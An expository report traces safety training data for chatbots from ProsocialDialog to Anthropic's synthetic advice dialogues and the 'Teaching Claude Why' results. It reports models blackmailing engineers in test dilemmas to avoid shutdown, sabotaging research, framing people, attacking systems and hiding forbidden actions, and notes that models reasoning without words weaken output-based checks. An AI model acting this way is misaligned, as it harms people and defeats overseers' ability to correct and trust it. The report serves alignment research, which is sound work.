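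The Moral Integrity Corpus is closer in form to Constitutional AI than ProsocialDialog is, because a chatbot gives an answer, a person states what is wrong with it, and the same person rewrites it. Ziems and colleagues suggested using the rewritten answers as alternative replies and the judgments to penalise a model during reinforcement learning. These uses roughly match the two stages of Constitutional AI, which came eight months later and had a model do the judging and rewriting. The similarity doesn't show that Constitutional AI drew on the corpus, because criticising a draft and then rewriting it is ordinary editing, and two teams could think of it independently.

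## 2023 to 2026: models write most of the safety data, and people keep fewer tasks

ProsocialDialog stayed in use longer than Prost, the chatbot that Kim and colleagues had trained on it. Other developers used it as one of many datasets, usually to teach a model how to object to something. Meanwhile, developers were learning to have models write such examples. By 2026, Anthropic had described a dataset in which a model wrote the user's message, the reply and the final revision.

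### Where ProsocialDialog ended up

Kim and colleagues trained COSMO, which replaced Prost, directly on ProsocialDialog and the 1.5 million conversations in *SODA*. They included ProsocialDialog, about 4% of the total, to help COSMO respond to unethical remarks. The main human tests of COSMO compared how natural, consistent and specific its replies were, so they don't show how ProsocialDialog affected its safety.

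*Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (2023) tested COSMO as a moderator of online discussions, both alone and with rules of thumb from Canary, and compared it with GPT-4 under various prompts. COSMO had not been trained to moderate, but the researchers thought a chatbot that recommends good conduct might make people more respectful.

Other researchers fine-tuned general-purpose models on ProsocialDialog. *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning* (2024) covers four such models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including Meta's Llama 2. After training on ProsocialDialog and then on a set of empathetic conversations, the models gave more prosocial replies to provocative remarks than to casual ones. The provocative remarks came from ProsocialDialog's own test set, so they resembled the training data. Training on ProsocialDialog would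 also produce this pattern because nearly all its guiding replies respond to someone who is in the wrong.

In that project, the models saw only one previous utterance before replying. Meade and colleagues drew their example conversations from the 42,000 in ProsocialDialog's training set and used at most two turns of each. Neither project kept the full conversations, in which crowdworkers had replied to a difficult speaker over several rounds at considerable cost.

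ProsocialDialog also went into training data for open-source chatbots. *THE OIG DATASET* (Nguyen, Suri and colleagues, 2023) introduced 43 million instructions assembled by volunteers around the open-data group LAION. One component includes both ProsocialDialog and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations. A smaller companion, OIG-moderation, is used to train models to label messages, so that chatbot operators can choose which labels to block. Its sources include data that Nguyen and colleagues call "prosocial", and one of its categories is "needs intervention", ProsocialDialog's label for emergencies. According to the project's code repository, *Open Instruction Generalist*, the safety data grew from 66,000 entries in the first version to 134,000 in the second.

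The company Together fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter moderation model on the first version. Volunteers trained several smaller models, and names such as "T5-Base-Rule-Of-Thumb" suggest that some of these models generated rules, as Canary did. Nguyen and colleagues described these models as still in development.

The link to OpenAssistant, LAION's attempt to build an open equivalent of ChatGPT, is weaker. *Reddit confessions dataset* (Shahul ES, 2023) added safety data to OpenAssistant in ProsocialDialog's format, with a confidence value for each safety label so that users could drop the doubtful ones. The confidence values suggest that a classifier assigned the labels, whereas ProsocialDialog's labels came from three workers' votes. OpenAssistant's volunteers therefore copied the format, but this doesn't establish that the OpenAssistant chatbots were trained on ProsocialDialog itself.

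The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which distributes ProsocialDialog, has since released larger datasets. WildJailbreak has 262,000 training examples and deals with attacks that people have devised to get past a chatbot's safety training. WildGuardMix has 92,000 labelled examples for judging whether a request or its reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. In ProsocialDialog, by contrast, a speaker mostly describes their own bad behaviour or prejudice and seldom asks the chatbot for help with it.

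### How much of the open data models wrote

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) lists 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and 17 December 2024. Nine appeared by the end of 2020, 33 in 2021 and 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Researchers created 112 of them only to test models. Just six, including ProsocialDialog, contain examples of good conversations meant for training.

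Language models, most often some version of GPT-3.5, wrote only 21 of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024 in full. People, mostly the researchers who published the datasets, wrote about half of all 144 datasets by hand. The 21 consist of prompts and multiple-choice questions, so the models were mostly writing tests rather than replies for a chatbot to imitate.

A count of datasets understates the models' share of the text, because the handwritten ones tend to be small. The smallest in the review has 40 prompts, written by its creators, while those with more than 100,000 entries usually came from templates or models. The review covers only data that anyone can download, which leaves out companies' own training data. The best evidence that models now write most safety data comes from what companies report about their own methods. Röttger and colleagues expected 2025 to set another record and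 planned to keep their online catalogue up to date, but no one seems to have published a newer count.

### From a written policy to a finished dialogue

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of such a method. In 2025 its researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and hardly covered situations in which a model acts on its own with tools.

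One of the datasets they built to close the gap contains conversations in which a user asks for advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight. The written policy is Anthropic's constitution, a long description of how Claude should think and behave. The drafting model was Claude Sonnet 4, which the team preferred to Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. The dialogues took shape in six steps:

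1. The team gives Claude the constitution and a short summary of the worrying behaviour, which here is a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude lists principles from the constitution that seem relevant.
2. For each principle, Claude proposes several types of prompt, and for each type it invents a scenario that would test the principle.
3. Claude turns the scenario into a user's message and a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation starts.
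4. Claude answers, then reviews the scenario, prompt and answer together and rewrites the prompt to make it better and less formulaic.
5. Claude answers the new prompt with a relevant part of the constitution added to its instructions. The team's practice is to remove such additions before training, so the trained model learns to answer that way without them.
6. A fresh copy of Claude reads the prompt and the answer beside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the answer to fit it more closely.

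The last step is critique and revision, much as in Constitutional AI, except that the model works from a whole section of a policy instead of one randomly drawn principle.

Kutasov and colleagues publish one dialogue that they picked at random. The user runs cybersecurity for a regional power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that might affect more than 10% of the network, a rule introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019. Attackers now exploit the delay, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a number because the choice depends on details of the grid it doesn't have and belongs with the operators and perhaps regulators. It asks what went wrong in 2019 and whether anyone has fixed it. It also suggests letting the system act alone where the effects are small and reversible, and speeding up approvals.

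Because nobody in this conversation has done anything wrong, the reply has to explain why a slow safeguard might be worth keeping and what could replace it. A crowdworker answering the fire-alarm prankster in ProsocialDialog could just condemn the prank.

### Results on the dilemma tests

The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude 4 had finished its main training before Anthropic published the blackmail research, so it could not have recognised the tests from reading about them. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

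| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas in which Claude behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies written under extra ethical instructions | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice dialogues, without the rewriting of replies (step 6) | – | 19% |
| Advice dialogues, without the rewriting of prompts (step 4) | – | 2% |
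| Advice dialogues, all steps | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude wrote tens of thousands of test-like dilemmas, and a model acting as judge kept only the roughly 10,000 in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Although these situations were very like the test, training on them only reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. Choosing replies by a preference model's score did even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

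The replies improved when the team gave Claude extra instructions for writing them. The best instructions were for Claude to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and argue against unjust rules, but leave the final decision to people. With these instructions, Claude spent more words weighing its obligations. In the sample reply written without them, Claude also rejects sabotage but mostly discusses the task. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from the behaviour alone. That fits the results, but the instructions changed the replies in several ways at once, and no experiment removed only the reasons.

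The advice dialogues did as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about 1/28 as much text. This is surprising because the model only learned to advise someone else facing a dilemma, while the tests put the model itself in one. But the dialogues and the tests overlap in content. The pipeline began from a description of the behaviour being tested, and many of the users in the dialogues are considering whether to get round some kind of oversight. The result shows that what a model learns from giving advice can carry over to its own actions, but it is weaker evidence that the training would carry over to a failing that nobody had thought to describe in step 1.

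Step 6 produced almost all of the improvement. Without it the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, even though Claude had written those replies with part of the constitution in its instructions. This fits with the results of Bai and colleagues, who had doubted the value of the critique but not that of the rewrite. It is odder that extra instructions alone worked so well for the test-like dilemmas and so poorly for the advice dialogues. When asked for advice, Claude may have tended to give sensible practical suggestions without mentioning the principles behind them, and the second pass may have added those principles.

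### Compared with ProsocialDialog

| | ProsocialDialog | Anthropic's advice dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| User's or troubled speaker's lines | GPT-3 or a social media author | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Replies | Crowdworkers, after a first question by GPT-3 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Norm | A rule of thumb for that remark | A section of the constitution |
| Revision | Another crowdworker | A fresh copy of Claude |
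| Check on each finished dialogue | Three crowdworkers, then one more | None described |
| Size | About 6.6 million words | About 3 million tokens |

ProsocialDialog's size is estimated from its 331,362 utterances, which average 20 words. By that estimate, it is at least twice as large as the newer dataset that nearly eliminated the misbehaviour in Claude, even though it took a lot of human work.

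Kutasov and colleagues judged whole datasets by training a model on each and measuring its behavior. They describe no step in which a person approves or rejects individual dialogues. Their method can reveal a fault that no reader would notice in any single reply, such as the missing rewrite, but if the tests come out well, it won't reveal a dialogue that contains bad advice. For example, a test about blackmail would not have caught a reply urging a rejected child to make peace with their family, like one a crowdworker wrote in ProsocialDialog.

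The two datasets share the idea that a reply should give reasons. Writing a rule before each reply had helped Prost only modestly, but Kim and colleagues measured how people rated the chatbot's replies to a misbehaving speaker. They did not test whether giving good advice made the chatbot itself behave better. Chatbots in 2022 could do little except talk, so there was less reason to test this.

### Does the good behaviour carry over?

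Training on test-like dilemmas lowered the score on the tests but did not improve results on a separate set of automated audits, which cover many more kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on the advice dialogues did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, which were not trained on those dilemmas. These newer models also differed from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways, so the experiment with Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

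Kutasov and colleagues point out another drawback. Once developers train a model on something close to a test, the test no longer helps them detect the broader problem, and the model may score well but be little better.

They also taught Claude the constitution through documents that imitate text from the internet. Claude listed about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, split these into several thousand narrower ones, and then drafted documents for each. A fresh copy of Claude rewrote each draft to match the constitution, and a scoring step removed any that still didn't. Training on more than 300 million tokens of these documents, including some stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%. The starting rate in these experimental models was far above Sonnet 4's average of 22%. A version with more emphasis on stories reached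 19%. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

OpenAI got much less encouraging results with a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes giving a model extra training on documents about AI, some showing aligned behaviour and some misaligned. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On realistic tests of chat and of acting as an agent, it made little difference whether the model had read the aligned or the misaligned documents. OpenAI calls these results early and remains hopeful about other versions of the method. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so their findings don't directly contradict each other, but Anthropic's success may not hold elsewhere.

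Anthropic's work also showed a sign of trouble. After the training, models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The models seem to have learned facts about a character named Claude without always applying them to themselves.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December post from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic about the general problem. It says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also describes recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to hide things they were not allowed to do. By then, Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every main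 model since Opus 4.5. The incidents show that a blackmail rate near zero is a weak guarantee of good behaviour in other situations, though they don't show that the methods failed, since the models might have behaved worse without them.

Lindsey gives another reason for concern about checks that rely on reading a model's output. Newer models solve more problems without putting their reasoning into words, so reviewers may learn less from a reply about why the model gave it. People and models that review synthetic dialogues see only the text.

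### What people still do

People still write most of the policy, though Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits several Claude models as contributors alongside many people inside and outside the company. The researchers who use the policy also decide which behaviour to worry about, and step 1 of the advice pipeline depends on that choice.

People read samples and write notes on what is wrong with them. According to the guidance for rewriting prompts in step 4, too many system prompts open with "You are", invented users introduce themselves by name, and their messages are longer and tidier than real ones. The instructions for the documents ban a list of overused names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily. Such faults are not visible in a single text, because one user named Sarah is not a problem. A person who reads a few dozen samples side by side can see the pattern, and adding a sentence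 to the prompt can correct it in thousands of texts.

People also calibrate models that act as judges, checking a sample by hand to see how far to trust the model's verdicts. Kim and colleagues did this for SODA. GPT-3.5 had written each conversation around an everyday fact, such as that someone who wants to get closer to a goal needs to take the first step. Three crowdworkers read each of 100 conversations, and by majority vote they found that 88 contained the fact. The team then asked GPT-3.5 the narrower question of whether each conversation contained the fact's main event (in this example, getting closer to the goal), and removed those it judged to lack it. On the sample, 97% of its "yes" answers were right. If the sample is typical, a judge that always answered "yes" would have been right nearly as often, because GPT-3.5 answered "yes" for 95% of the conversations, which means at least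 92% of them contained the event.

This calibration concerned relevance. For safety, the team used Canary and a commercial toxicity detector. Canary was trained on the votes of ProsocialDialog's crowdworkers, so their judgments helped decide which of GPT-3.5's conversations to keep, although the workers never read them.

### Does a human check add anything?

The case that human work adds little is strongest for ordinary conversation. Crowdworkers chose between pairs of dialogues drawn from SODA and two human-written datasets, with 300 dialogues from each. They preferred SODA's by a wide margin on nearly every criterion, including how naturally the conversation flowed. In a separate test, judges preferred COSMO's replies to the human-written originals by 55% to 45%. SODA's vocabulary is also more varied than ProsocialDialog's, scoring 68.0 against 60.2 on a measure of how long a text runs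 before its words start to repeat, though part of that gap must come from ProsocialDialog's narrower range of topics.

SODA's 1.5 million conversations cost about two cents each, or roughly $30,000 in total, about what WANLI's team had paid its reviewers.

Some evidence from outside dialogue supports this. Classifiers trained on a largely unchecked inference dataset by Hosseini and colleagues did better on tests of factual consistency than classifiers trained on WANLI. A human check can also be weaker than it looks, since crowdworkers tend to adopt a model's suggestions.

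Preferences between chatty dialogues are weak evidence about the quality of safety data, because a judge who reads two conversations can tell which flows better but can't see a bias across the whole collection. SODA addressed one such risk, bias in the choice of names, by using a program to replace every name with a random one from a list of 10,000 common in the United States. This was probably more effective than any number of reviewers would have been, though it leaves out less common names.

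Unchecked labels can also be badly wrong, as many of ToxiGen's toxic labels were. Later models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but someone has to check a sample to confirm this.

The results for the advice dialogues suggest that whether replies are checked may matter less than what the checker can change. Filtering the test-like dilemmas removed the bad replies but left thousands of acceptable, uninstructive ones, which taught Claude little. Rewriting improved every reply. Many of the human reviewers of 2020 to 2022, including WANLI's, worked under rules that pushed them towards filtering or very light editing, so their results are a poor guide to what people could add by rewriting with a policy at hand.

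No one seems to have tested whether human correction of model-written safety dialogues changes how a model trained on them behaves. Researchers could have people correct half of a set of drafts, train the same model separately on each half, and compare how the two versions behave on unfamiliar tests. ProsocialDialog would have suited this experiment because people proofread all 58,137 of its dialogues, but Kim and colleagues released only the corrected text, not GPT-3's original lines.
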